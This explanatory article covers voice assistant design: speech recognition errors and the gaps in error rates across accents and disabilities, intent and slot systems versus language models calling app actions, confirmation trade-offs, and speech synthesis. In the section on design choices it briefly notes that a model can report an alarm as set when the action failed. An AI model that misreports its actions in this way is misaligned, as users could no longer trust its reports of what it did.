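| text Aoife | −0.5 | −9.0 | −9.5 | −5.5 |

The name Aoife fits the sound best but ranks last, so the search drops it, and later words in the sentence can't restore it. If the recogniser gives a bonus to names in the contact list during the search, Aoife ranks first. But if the contact list also includes an Eva, both names get the bonus and Eva again ranks higher, with a score of −3.0 to Aoife's −5.5. *PARCO* (2025), which trains a recogniser to separate names that sound alike, notes that even the most advanced systems still make such mistakes.

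Engineers have found several ways to supply this context, which can include playlists, places and the names of installed apps as well as contacts. In *Personalized Speech recognition on mobile devices* (2016), Google researchers replaced the names in their training text with a placeholder for "any contact" and had the phone fill in the user's own list. The language model could then learn that a contact often follows "text" without having seen the particular name. The method helped most when the assistant had already narrowed the choice to two people by asking which John the user meant. In newer systems, a neural network can take in the list itself and learn when to use an entry. *Robust Acoustic and Semantic Contextual Biasing in Neural Transducers for Speech Recognition* (2023) develops this approach further.

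The size of the bonus matters. *WeNet 2.0* (2022) tested a range of bonuses on 107 Mandarin recordings that contained people's names and 107 that did not. With no bonus, the error rate on the recordings with names was 14.9 per cent. A bonus of 7 cut it to 6.2 per cent and hardly affected the other recordings. A bonus of 10 gave slightly worse results on the recordings with names and raised the error rate on the others from 7.5 to 8.1 per cent, presumably because the recogniser began to find names that nobody had said. An English equivalent would be transcribing "see if a train is late" as "see Aoife train is late". The test was small and supplied only names that occurred in the recordings, whereas a real contact list has hundreds of wrong candidates for every right one.

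In *Peeking Into The Future For Contextual Biasing*, Selvakumar, Tseng and colleagues at Samsung (2025) had a network predict several pieces of text at once, so that it could evaluate a whole name before outputting its first syllable. This cut errors on names by up to half in tests on audiobooks, not on requests to an assistant.

### Deciding that the speaker has finished

A voice assistant uses a program called an endpointer to detect when someone has finished speaking a request. In dictation, people usually press a button when they are done. Once the endpointer detects the end of a request, the recogniser finalises its transcript and the assistant starts the next step, such as contacting a server. If the endpointer responds too early, the assistant acts on an incomplete request such as "text Mum I'll be", but if it waits too long, every request feels slow.

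The simplest way to detect the end of a request is to wait for a fixed length of silence, but people also pause in the middle of sentences. In *Two-pass Endpoint Detection for Speech Recognition*, Raju, Khare and colleagues (2024) describe a more elaborate method that they tested at Amazon. A small network estimates from the sound, frame by frame, whether the speech has ended. The transducer can also output a special "end" symbol. When either signals the end, a second network checks the decision against the sound and the transcript so far. This network can learn that "text Mum I'll be" is probably unfinished and keep the microphone open. A pause of 1.74 seconds ends the request regardless of the second network's result.

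The extra check reduced early cut-offs by 16 per cent on ordinary requests and by 32 per cent on a set of requests that the earlier system had cut short. The typical delay stayed at 0.3 seconds, but the slowest 1 per cent of requests had delays of more than 1.3 seconds, up from 1.1.

A setting that suits most people can work badly for others. Lea and colleagues examined an Apple endpointer whose threshold cut off 3 per cent of requests from the general population. Among 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter, it cut off 23.8 per cent, and seven of them lost more than half of their requests. A higher threshold reduced cut-offs in this group to 2.5 per cent but increased the typical delay from 0.45 to 2.19 seconds. Most people would find that wait irritating, so letting users choose the threshold, or adapting it to each speaker, makes more sense than using one threshold for everybody.

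### Word error rate and what it hides

The standard measure of a transcript is its word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words spoken

Software lines up the transcript with what the person said using as few corrections as possible. If the recogniser turns "text Mum I'll be ten minutes late" into "text Tom I'll be ten late", it has substituted one word, deleted another and added none. The word error rate is (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 7, or 29 per cent.

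| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| text Tom I'll be ten late | 1 substitution, 1 deletion | 29% | Tom gets a puzzling message |
| text Tom I'll be ten minutes late | 1 substitution | 14% | Tom gets Mum's message |
| text Mum I will be ten minute late | 2 substitutions, 1 insertion | 43% | Mum gets the message and understands it |

Only the transcript with the highest error rate lets the assistant do what the user asked. Averaging over many requests can hide this problem even more. If a recogniser gets the recipient wrong in 20 of 100 such requests and makes no other mistakes, one message in five goes to the wrong person, but the word error rate is only 2.9 per cent (20 errors ÷ 700 words).

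*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of this kind. One system transcribed "how do you spell exercise" as "how do you feel exercise", a word error rate of 20 per cent, and another as "how to spell exercise", a rate of 40 per cent. The challenge also scored how well transcripts preserved meaning, and across 29 systems this score and word error rate ranked the entries almost identically, with a correlation of −0.96. Word error rate is therefore reasonable for comparing recognisers overall, but a poor guide to whether a particular request will succeed.

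For an assistant, a more direct measure is the intent error rate, the share of requests that lead to the wrong action. Lea and colleagues found that for people with a severe stutter, the word error rate was 49.2 per cent but the intent error rate was 18.4 per cent, because the next stage could often recover the request from an inaccurate transcript. For people with a mild stutter, both rates were just under 5 per cent.

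Very short answers also matter, such as "mm-hm" or "uh-uh" in reply to "Ready to send it?" In clinical conversations, systems from Google and Amazon got such sounds wrong more than 90 per cent of the time, according to *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of studies. Researchers often delete these sounds before they calculate an error rate, so a published rate may leave these errors out entirely.

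### Apple's 2026 dictation comparison

Apple has published a preference test for its new dictation system, but no word error rate. Judges who compared its output side by side with the previous system's preferred the new one in 44.7 per cent of cases and the old one in 17.6 per cent, which presumably leaves 37.7 per cent with no preference. The new system won about 72 per cent of the judgments that favoured one side. It also won on each of six narrower questions, which covered punctuation, capital letters, layout, meaning, style, and the handling of hesitations and repetitions.

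This is good evidence that people like the new output better, and it covers qualities that word error rate doesn't measure. It doesn't show how often the new system is wrong. A judge can prefer the better of two bad transcripts, or choose the one with neater commas when both name the wrong recipient. The result also doesn't show how the system compares with competitors, and Apple doesn't give the number of judges or break the result down by accent, age or disability. The new system could have received 72 per cent of clear preferences and still produced worse results for some groups of speakers.

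Outside tests have compared an earlier Apple transcription system with competitors. heise online's *Speech-to-text* describes one in which Apple's software transcribed a seven-and-a-half-minute recording in 9 seconds, while a version of OpenAI's Whisper took 40 seconds but was more accurate.

### Who gets more errors

The best-known study of unequal error rates is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). It tested speech-to-text services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The researchers selected 2,141 short recordings from each group, matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender, for a total of 19.8 hours.

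The average word error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Apple's service had the highest rates, at 45 and 23 per cent respectively, possibly because it transcribed speech as it arrived while the others seem to have waited for the whole recording. The averages understate the practical difference. If a transcript is useless when more than half its words are wrong, 23 per cent of the Black speakers' recordings produced useless transcripts, against 1.6 per cent of the white speakers'.

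Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause. The services' vocabularies included nearly all the words each group used, and the Black speakers' sentences were, on average, slightly easier for publicly available language models to predict. But when the researchers compared 206 short phrases that speakers from both groups had said in identical words, such as "and my mother was a", the error rates for Black speakers were still roughly double. This suggests that the problem lies in the acoustic models, probably because the training data included too few recordings of Black speakers. The white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so region may account for part of the gap. However, errors also rose with the number of features of African American English in a recording, which region alone would not explain.

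These figures cover services from before 2020 and long interview answers, so they do not measure how often Siri misunderstands a Black user today. Newer research suggests the problem has not gone away by itself.

#### Accents and dialects

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings with varied English accents. In each set, they compared the error rate for a standard American or southern British accent with the rate for the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it had started to grow again.

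Progress was also uneven. From one release to the next, errors for speakers from one Ugandan language background, Nkore, rose by as much as 65 points. That jump came from a Meta model designed to cover more than a thousand languages, so it doesn't show that an update to an existing product failed these speakers. The researchers tested only 16 recognisers, which did not include Apple's, and could have missed a modest improvement. Their results suggest a lack of steady progress for the worst-served accents.

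Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, asked which features of speech cause the errors. They ran five recognisers on 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. When a speaker shortened the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test", the recognisers mostly got just that word wrong. When a speaker left out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", errors rose across the utterance. Larger or better-trained versions made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

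This complicates the 2020 explanation, because grammar seems to matter as well as pronunciation. Koenecke and colleagues had already found a hint of this in the language model GPT-2, which gave "he a pastor" a much lower probability than "he's a pastor". Some of these errors may be harmless in an assistant, since "she is happy" counts as a mistake but keeps the meaning, though the text is still wrong for someone who wants to send a message in their own words.

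The effect of gender is less consistent. Koenecke and colleagues found the highest error rates among Black men, but *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites later work in which women who spoke minority dialects fared worst. Testing a system for gender and dialect separately can therefore miss problems that affect particular combinations of the two.

#### Age and speech impairments

The evidence on age is thinner. Metzger and colleagues cite studies from 2007 and 2008 that found more errors for children and elderly people, but the systems they tested have little in common with current ones.

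Recent figures for speech impairments are much better. Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on people with dysarthria, a weakness or poor control of the muscles used in speech, caused in these speakers by cerebral palsy or motor neurone disease. The leading services got only 1 to 2 per cent of words wrong for the speakers with mild dysarthria. For severe dysarthria, every service got more than 51 per cent wrong, and the large multimodal models did no better than conventional recognisers. Only eight people were tested, two of them with mild dysarthria, so the exact figures could easily change with different speakers, but the gap between mild and severe cases would probably still be large.

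Suitable training data helps a great deal. In the challenge that Zheng and colleagues ran, teams could train their systems on recordings from several hundred people with speech disabilities, most of whom had Parkinson's disease. On speakers new to the systems, the winning team's system got 8.1 per cent of words wrong, compared with 17.8 per cent for an unmodified version of Whisper. The next version of Whisper got 22.8 per cent wrong, so a developer who upgraded to it would have made recognition worse for these users.

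Small adjustments can help too. Lea and colleagues gave the language model more weight, raised the penalty for extra words (w and p in the formula above), and removed repeated words from the transcripts. For people with a moderate or severe stutter, the word error rate fell from 25.4 to 9.9 per cent. Developers can also adapt a model to one person's voice, although *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) cautions that word error rate alone cannot show whether the result is useful to that person.

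### How a builder would test for this

A builder should record people from each group the assistant is meant to serve, making the same kinds of request in the places where they would normally make them. Some requests should use identical wording, as in the comparison by Koenecke and colleagues, to separate pronunciation from word choice. Others should be spontaneous, because people hesitate and rephrase when they are not reading. None of the speakers should appear in the training data.

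For each group, the results should include the word error rate and the shares of wrong recipients, wrong actions and requests cut off early. They should also include a typical and a near-worst delay, such as the median and 90th percentile used in *Streaming Endpointer for Spoken Dialogue using Neural Audio Codecs and Label-Delayed Training* (2025). Results for individual speakers are needed too, because a group average of 10 per cent could mean 10 per cent for everyone, or 50 per cent for one person in five and zero for the rest.

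The test also has to be large enough. Suppose the recogniser picks the wrong recipient in 2 per cent of requests from one group and 4 per cent from another. With 100 requests per group, the typical error in the measured difference is about 2.4 points, so a real gap of 2 points could easily be missed. With 1,000 requests per group, the error falls to about 0.8 points. Even this figure is too low, because requests from the same person tend to fail for the same reason. Fifty people making 20 requests each are therefore much more informative than five people making 200 each. To allow for this, a builder can repeatedly draw random samples of speakers, keeping each speaker's requests together, and measure how much the gap varies.

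The builder should then repeat the test before every update and hold back any version that makes a group's results clearly worse, even if the overall average improves. Developers rarely seem to do this in public. Metzger and colleagues found 61 benchmark evaluations in developers' technical reports on their recognisers, and only 12 took any account of accents. Logs of everyday use cannot replace such tests, because people the assistant keeps misunderstanding tend to stop using it, and later logs then lack their failed requests.

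## Working out what is wanted and doing it

The speech recogniser produces a line of text, such as "text Mum I'll be ten minutes late". A person can see that "text" is an instruction, "Mum" is the recipient and the rest is the message, but nothing in the line marks these roles. Someone who says "Find the text Mum sent about being ten minutes late" uses many of the same words but wants a search, not a new message.

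For most of their history, voice assistants have sorted each request into one of a fixed set of types. The newest ones give a large language model the request and a list of actions the device can carry out.

### Intents and slots

In the older method, the assistant identifies an intent, which is the type of action the user wants, such as sending a message or setting a timer. It also fills in the intent's slots, which are the details the action needs. For a message, the slots are the recipient and the text.

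A model first scores the request against every intent. For example, it might give 4.0 to "send a message", 1.5 to "search messages" and 0.5 to "create a reminder". To turn these scores into probabilities, the program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6. It then divides each of these numbers by their sum, giving probabilities of 90, 7 and 3 per cent. If the highest probability is too low, the assistant can ask the user to rephrase.

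The model also labels each word with the slot it belongs to.

| Word | Label |
|---|---|
| text | no slot |
| Mum | recipient |
| I'll | message text, first word |
| be, ten, minutes, late | message text, continued |

A word's label depends on the rest of the sentence. In "remind me to text Mum in ten minutes", the words "ten minutes" belong in the slot for the time of the reminder. If the recipient slot is empty, a rule makes the assistant ask who the message is for. Once the slots are filled, ordinary software carries out the action.

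The first Siri organised this knowledge in what its makers called active ontologies. An ontology here is a map of the concepts in one area of life and the links between them. The map for booking a restaurant linked the booking to a place, a type of food, a date, a time and a number of people. Each concept came with rules for spotting it, so "for two" filled in the number of people, for example. The program used the concepts that a request activated to identify which area the request belonged to, and used the empty ones to decide what to ask next.

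From 2015, Amazon let outside developers add abilities to Alexa, called skills, by listing intents, slots and sample sentences such as "tell {person} I'm {duration} late". Amazon's software trained a model on the samples. Users often had to name the skill in their request, as in "Alexa, ask Train Times when the next one leaves", so they had to remember what they had installed and what it was called. Apple opened Siri to outside apps in 2016, but only for a short list of tasks that included messaging, payments and booking rides.

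#### Why unforeseen wording fails

People can ask for the same thing in many ways. Just 12 ways to ask for a message, 6 ways to refer to one's mother and 15 ways to describe a short delay make 1,080 possible sentences. Developers don't have to list them all, because a model trained on sample sentences can handle others that resemble them. But "Mum's expecting me at six and the bus hasn't come, so warn her" resembles none of the obvious samples. The model may find no likely intent, or choose the wrong one and set an alarm for six.

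A slot can also contain words that the program recognises but can't use. Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026) describes asking for "a romantic place for Italian food near my office". The old Siri always failed on "near my office", while a test version of the new one handled it easily. A program has to work out where the user's office is before it can search for restaurants nearby.

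Requests with two parts are also difficult, because a form usually holds only one intent. "Text Mum I'll be late and move dinner to seven" needs two forms, and the software has to find where the first request ends and the second begins.

The method is fast, it limits the assistant to actions that someone has programmed, and engineers can test each intent separately. People soon learn a few phrases that work for timers and light switches.

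### A language model with a list of actions

An Apple engineer said in a question session (Apple, 2026) that commands to the old Siri had to be very specific and follow a certain structure. In the rebuilt version, a large language model processes the request and picks the action.

The model takes in one long text made up of several parts. These include the user's request, instructions from the assistant's makers, descriptions of the available actions, and any information from the phone or the screen that seems relevant. It then produces more text, piece by piece. This can be an answer for the user or a call, which is a line in a fixed format that software can carry out. For the message to Mum, the call might look like this:

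send_message(recipient: Mum, text: "I'll be ten minutes late")

Software reads the call, carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model can then produce another call or a reply. Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* gives the example "Text my wife her plane ticket", which requires at least one call to find the ticket and another to send it.

#### Describing an app to the model

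App developers have to describe what their apps contain and can do. In Apple's terms, an entity is an item of content, such as a contact, a message or a photo. Apple also defines standard actions, called schemas, and groups them into areas such as mail, photos and messages. The schema for sending a message specifies a recipient and content. Developers connect the schemas to their app's existing code and do not have to write sample sentences.

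In Apple's demonstration, a user tells Siri to message Glow, a character in a sample chat app, and ask what movies Glow recommends. Siri matches the name to a contact entity and passes the contact and the text to the app. The app sends the message without opening on the screen, then returns it to the system as another entity so that a follow-up request can refer to it.

#### Finding the relevant information

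The model cannot process years of messages for every request, so other software has to select what to give it. Apple's engineers said the on-device model available to developers handles at most 4,096 tokens at a time, including its output. Tokens are words or pieces of words, so this is roughly 3,000 English words. The server model handles about 32,000 tokens.

Much of this selection relies on the Spotlight index. According to Apple, the index matches by meaning, so a request for messages "about movies" can find one that mentions only a film's title. In such indexes, a neural network usually turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can then compare the lists with a cosine score, as the phone does with voices. When an app's data is too large to index or changes too often, Siri can pass the user's words to the app to search, but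 this loses the index's matching by meaning.

Apps can also indicate to the system which items are on the screen. If a message from Mum is open, this helps the model work out who "her" is in "tell her I'll be ten minutes late". Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, explained in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* that Siri retrieves facts from a separate Apple service for questions about current events.

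Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes the system orchestrator as the layer that manages how data moves between all these parts. The orchestrator also passes harder requests to models on servers.

### The message to Mum, both ways

| | Intents and slots | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The seven words of the request | The request, descriptions of actions, and selected information from the phone and screen |
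| Interpretation | Chooses "send a message" from a fixed list and labels the words | Writes a call to the send-message action |
| Message text | Copies the labelled words from the transcript | Writes the text into the call |
| Finding Mum | Looks for "Mum" in the contact list | Matches "Mum" to a contact entity, possibly with help from the context |
| Missing details | A rule for the empty slot triggers a question | The system or the model asks |
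| Sending | The Messages app | The Messages app |

Both methods should give the same result for this request, but the language model has an advantage when someone says "let my mother know the bus is stuck, I'll be ten minutes behind".

The difference in the message text row is less obvious. The older method copies words from the transcript, so it can leave some out but can't add any. A language model writes the message again, even when it only has to repeat what the user said. It can therefore turn "tell Mum I'm going to be late" into "I'm going to be late", which is what Mum should receive. But it can also make the message more polite than the user intended, or change "ten" to "twenty".

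#### Checks before the message leaves the phone

The software first needs a recipient and a text. If two contacts fit "Mum", it has to find out which one the user means. An Apple engineer explains in *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX* that Siri may do this before it runs the app's code.

The system then assesses the risk of the action. Apple's *Secure your app* explains that each standard action carries information about its possible effects, such as deleting something, sending data out or changing shared content. The system combines this with the current state of the device. If the risk is high, it asks the user to confirm and does not run the action if the user declines. This check happens outside the language model, so it still works when the model has chosen the wrong action. Another check can require the user to unlock the phone first, according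 to *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, a reply on Apple's developer forum.

By default, Siri repeats a text message and asks for confirmation before sending it, according to Rees's *Send Text Messages via Siri Automatically without Confirmation* (2026). Apple's programming tools will not build an app if its developer adopts the standard action for sending messages but not the one for drafting them, because Siri needs a draft to show when it asks for confirmation.

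The automatic checks cannot establish whether the message is the one the user wanted. If the recogniser mistakenly outputs "Tom" and the contacts include a Tom, the call is still complete and valid. Only the user can catch the mistake, by listening to the read-back.

### Design choices and their failures

#### Fixed actions or free generation

Users can phrase a request to Siri however they like, but the model has to express it through a fixed set of actions, whose schemas Apple wrote in advance. At the question session, a developer asked why Apple hadn't chosen something more flexible, such as letting apps describe their abilities in ordinary text. The engineers replied that fixed schemas make Siri's behaviour more consistent and predictable across apps, and help protect privacy.

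The drawback is that some apps don't fit the schemas. The developer of a time-tracking app complained that the schemas for timers and calendars only roughly matched what the app does, and another developer pointed out that finance had no schema. Apple suggests combining the schemas that do fit, or using a general one that opens the app's own search. A developer can also define a shortcut with set phrases, but then users once again have to know the right words.

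Restricting a model to a fixed set of actions limits the errors it can make, but it can still pick a valid action that the user didn't ask for. It can also fill in a missing detail with a plausible guess, such as a time for "dinner with Mum on Friday", when the assistant should have asked the user. Or it can generate a message confirming that an alarm is set when the action failed. Builders can prevent this last error by having ordinary software produce the confirmation from the actual result, so that "alarm set for 7:30" appears only if the alarm exists.

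#### When to ask for confirmation

A question before every action would make an assistant tedious, and a wrong action can be expensive. One way to weigh the two is to ask for confirmation only when

p × d × C > c

Here p is the probability that the proposed action is wrong, d is the share of mistakes the user would notice when asked, C is the harm done by a wrong action, and c is the inconvenience of the question. Suppose 3 per cent of proposed actions are wrong, users notice 80 per cent of the mistakes, and each question takes 4 seconds. Asking is then worthwhile if a mistake is worse for the user than losing 4 ÷ (0.03 × 0.8) = 167 seconds, or nearly three minutes. A wrong timer does less harm than that. A message to the wrong person may do more, and deleting the wrong photo album almost certainly does.

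The share of mistakes people notice when asked to confirm, d, depends on how often the assistant asks. People who have to confirm everything tend to say "yes" without listening. If they notice only 20 per cent of mistakes, asking saves time overall only when a mistake would waste more than 11 minutes. Unnecessary questions about timers could therefore make people more likely to miss mistakes when the assistant asks about deletions.

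This is a good argument for Apple's approach of adjusting confirmations to the risk. It also shows what users give up with the setting Rees recommends, which makes Siri send texts immediately. For someone who mostly texts one person and whose speech Siri transcribes well, p is small and the setting makes sense. But the recognition errors described earlier are much more common for some speakers, and for them the confirmation is a more valuable check.

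#### When to hand over to another model

Assistants can also pass a request to another company's model. *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026) reports that in an early test version of the rebuilt Siri's app, users could hold a finger on the text field to choose ChatGPT instead of the default, Siri. The previous Siri had been able to pass requests to ChatGPT itself since December 2024, normally after asking the user's permission.

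Leaving the choice to users makes it clear which company receives the question, but they have to know that the option exists and guess which model will do better. An automatic handover saves them the trouble, but the assistant may hand over too rarely and give a poor answer when a better one was available. It may also hand over too readily, sending private details to another company for no benefit or passing on a question such as "when does Mum land?" to a model that has no access to Mum's messages. Users may also not notice which model answered.

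### How errors add up

For a voice assistant to carry out the request "Text my wife her plane ticket", at least five things must go right. The recogniser must get the words right, the model must choose suitable actions, the search must find the right ticket, the system must identify the right contact, and the app must send the ticket in a form she can open. If each of these five stages worked 95 per cent of the time and errors were independent, the whole request would succeed about 77 per cent of the time.

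| Number of stages | All stages succeed | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 90% | about 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 86% | about 1 in 7 |
| 5 | 77% | nearly 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 60% | 2 in 5 |

For a voice assistant with five stages to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each stage would have to work about 99 per cent of the time. With ten stages, each would have to work about 99.5 per cent of the time.

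With the same test scores for its five stages, the assistant can succeed on anywhere from 75 to 95 per cent of requests, depending on how the errors overlap. It reaches 95 per cent if all five stages fail on the same difficult requests, and 75 per cent if no two stages ever fail on the same request. Apple advises developers to test an action by itself first, then check that the system can find the app's content, and finally try whole requests through Siri.

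If checks and corrections fix half the mistakes at each stage, the success rate per stage rises from 95 to 97.5 per cent, and the success rate over five stages rises from 77 to 88 per cent. A language model can make some of these corrections, for example by searching again when the first search finds no ticket. It is less likely to correct an error that looks plausible, such as choosing the ticket for last year's flight.

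### Why the new Siri took until 2026

In June 2024, Apple announced a Siri that would use personal information and act inside apps. It released a rebuilt Siri with these abilities in September 2026, which Fortune (2026) describes as delivering the improvements promised in 2024.

Federighi explained the delay in an interview with Ulanoff (2025), *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*. Apple had planned two versions of the underlying design. The first was working when Apple announced the features, and Apple was confident it could release them by December 2024, or by spring 2025 at the latest. Engineers spent months improving the search and extending the system to more app actions, but the quality remained too low. Federighi has also said that the first version became less reliable when requests differed from those expected, which is a serious weakness because people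 can ask Siri anything.

In spring 2025, Apple announced the delay and moved to the second design. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had also stopped marketing the improved Siri.

Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, gave a slightly different account in June 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*. He said the first version let the original Siri call tools, and that it worked but fell short of what Apple wanted. Apple then "tore it to the ground" and rebuilt it on new models, he said. A year earlier, Federighi had denied that the second design meant starting again, and described the first design as about half of the second.

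The two statements may refer to different stages of the work, since the new models from the collaboration with Google came later. Both suggest that the first version combined old and new parts. Such a system needs a way to choose which part handles each request, which adds another stage that can fail. This could help explain why the system worked in demonstrations but not in general use, but Apple has not published error rates for either version.

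Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a US lawsuit that accused it of advertising AI features that did not yet exist, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Apple’s $250 million Siri settlement just got approved, here’s who gets paid*). Eligible iPhone owners have until 21 December 2026 to claim up to $95 (CBS News, *Apple settlement offers eligible iPhone owners up to $95*).

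### Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025, and Google began early access to Gemini for Home that October. Both work on speakers and displays that people already owned, so users often kept the same device and wake word while the system behind them changed.

Alexa+ uses several models, including Amazon's own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. Amazon groups instructions and connections to other services into what it calls experts, each for one kind of task, such as controlling lights or playing music. Amazon also said that Alexa+ would be able to use websites by itself, for example to find and book someone to repair an oven. With this ability, it would not need a prepared action for every task, but a website can change its layout at any time, and more steps can go wrong. Apple's schemas cover fewer tasks and should behave more predictably.

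Gemini for Home uses Google's Gemini models and replaces Google Assistant on speakers and displays. Like Alexa+, it mainly serves a household, while the rebuilt Siri relies heavily on one person's messages, emails and photos. A shared speaker could read those messages aloud to anyone in the room, which may be one reason the new Siri did not extend to the HomePod when Apple's engineers discussed it in June 2026. Set-phrase shortcuts still worked there.

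Simple household commands are a hard test for language models, because fixed intents already handled them well. Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart-home products for The Verge, wrote in late 2025 that Alexa+ often failed to run her coffee-making routine and gave a different explanation almost every time. A fixed intent would have matched the same words to the same routine each morning. A language model can interpret the same command differently on different days, partly because many systems choose among likely outputs at random. Builders can reduce this variation by sending familiar commands straight to fixed intents and leaving the rest to the language model, but then they again need a reliable way to identify which commands are familiar.

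### What independent tests have found

In 2019 the investment firm Loup Ventures tested the previous generation of assistants by asking Google Assistant, Siri and Alexa 800 questions each on phones. Google Assistant answered 93 per cent correctly, Siri 83 per cent and Alexa 80 per cent. All three understood the wording of nearly every question, so most of the failures came after speech recognition. No public test of similar size seems to have compared the rebuilt Siri, Alexa+ and Gemini for Home yet.

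Reviewers have tried the new Siri on smaller sets of tasks, mostly in test versions. Techlicious compared it with the old one for a couple of weeks. The reviewer asked the new Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked which other alarms were set around that time. Siri named those for 7:33 and 7:36 and turned them on when told to do so "as well". The reviewer called the new Siri a clear improvement but was disappointed by a couple of its most heavily promoted features. A Cult of Mac reviewer repeated three of Apple's main demonstrations using personal data, and nearly all the attempts worked as well as Apple's. *The New Siri AI*, a review of a summer test version, concluded that the language model understood most requests, though dictation still lagged behind.

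These reviews agree that the new Siri handles natural wording much better than the old one, but they give less information about how often it fails. Cult of Mac tested requests like those in Apple's own demonstrations, which Apple had the most reason to get right.

Christoffel reports that the technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests and was impressed. A test of that size still leaves some uncertainty. If 110 of 125 randomly chosen requests succeeded, for example, the 88 per cent success rate would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. A reviewer's requests are also not a random sample of what people ask.

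Repeated use also exposes failures that a single trial can miss. Suppose an assistant runs a coffee routine correctly nine times out of ten. A reviewer who tries it once will probably report that it works, while someone who uses it every morning will see it fail about three times a month.

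## Giving the assistant a voice

Siri's read-back of the message to Mum starts as text, which speech synthesis turns into a voice. For someone who is driving, that voice may be the only sign that Siri has addressed the message to Tom instead.

### From text to sound

Written text leaves out much of what a person needs to know to read it aloud. A 2017 Apple article divides reading aloud into steps, which we can follow with the sentence "Dr Lee will read it at 7:30 on St John St".

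Software first writes out numbers and abbreviations as words. "Dr" can mean "doctor" or, in an address, "drive", and "St" can mean "saint" or "street". The software then gives each word a pronunciation, which is a series of speech sounds with the stress marked. "Read" can rhyme with "need", but in "Dr Lee has read it" it rhymes with "red". The usual English spelling rules give the wrong sounds for some names, such as Aoife, so an assistant may find her in the contact list but mispronounce her name.

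A model then predicts the sentence's prosody, which is how long each sound lasts and how the pitch moves. Prosody can make "You want to text Mum" a statement or a question. The last step produces the waveform, the series of numbers that drives the loudspeaker. This step can't correct earlier mistakes, so even a flawless voice will read "St John St" as "saint John saint" if the first step expanded the second "St" wrongly.

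### Joining recorded fragments

For years, Siri's voice consisted of pieces of an actor's speech. The actor spent 10 to 20 hours in a studio reading material such as audiobooks, navigation instructions and jokes. Software cut the recordings into half-phones, each about half of one speech sound, and stored 1 to 2 million of them. To say a new sentence, the device picked a recorded fragment for each half-phone in the sentence and joined the fragments. Engineers call this method unit selection.

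The phone looked for the series of fragments with the lowest total cost:

total cost = a × (sum of target costs) + b × (sum of joining costs)

The target cost measures how far a fragment differs from the predicted pitch, length and sound. The joining cost measures how abruptly the sound changes between neighbouring fragments. Engineers choose the weights a and b. Suppose both weights are 1 and a sound needs two fragments. The candidates are A1 and A2 for the first half, and B1 and B2 for the second.

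| Fragments | Target costs | Joining cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B1 | 1 + 1 | 5 | 7 |
| A1, B2 | 1 + 2 | 4 | 7 |
| A2, B1 | 2 + 1 | 3 | 6 |
| A2, B2 | 2 + 2 | 0 | 4 |

A1 and B1 are the best individual matches, but they join badly. A2 and B2 have the lowest total because the actor said them one after the other, so they join without an audible seam. The search through real fragments works step by step, like the scoring in the wake-phrase detector.

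Starting with iOS 10 in 2016, a neural network predicted the target values and how much each could reasonably vary. Even a small jump in pitch adds a large penalty in a steady vowel, where the network predicts little variation, but a much smaller one during a quick change from one consonant to the next. In side-by-side comparisons, listeners clearly preferred the iOS 10 voices to those of iOS 9.

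The method still depends on finding suitable fragments. If the actor never recorded anything like the sentence Siri has to say, every available combination may have an audible flaw.

### Neural synthesis on the phone

A neural network can generate the sound of speech without storing any recordings. *On-device neural speech synthesis* (Achanta, Antony and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apple made this work on a phone, using two networks trained on 36 hours of speech from a woman and 22 hours from a man.

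The first network takes in the speech sounds, word boundaries and punctuation, and predicts a spectrum for every 10 milliseconds. It also works out the rhythm and pitch, so it needs no separate prosody model. The second network turns each spectrum into 240 readings of the sound wave, or 24,000 per second. Each reading depends on the one before, which makes the process slow. The engineers changed the second network to produce two readings per step, which halved the part of the calculation that takes the most computing.

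An early version of the first network also made a new kind of mistake, in which it sometimes lost its position in the text when a sentence contained repeated patterns. Unit selection avoids this problem because it picks a fragment for every sound in order. Achanta and colleagues fixed the network by making it move through the text one step at a time, without skipping.

At first, the neural voice took ten times as long to start speaking as the older one. The engineers then had the phone play each piece of sound while it generated the next, and the delay fell to less than 0.18 seconds. The two networks take up about 73 MB, compared with 458 MB for the recorded fragments.

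The neural system improved most on unfamiliar text. Listeners rated sentences from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). For the female voice, on sentences like those the actor had recorded, unit selection scored 4.15 and the neural system 4.53. On sentences from sources such as Wikipedia and news articles, unit selection fell to 3.44 and the neural system to 4.28. That improvement matters more for the rebuilt Siri than it did for the old one, because a language model can write sentences that no scriptwriter foresaw.

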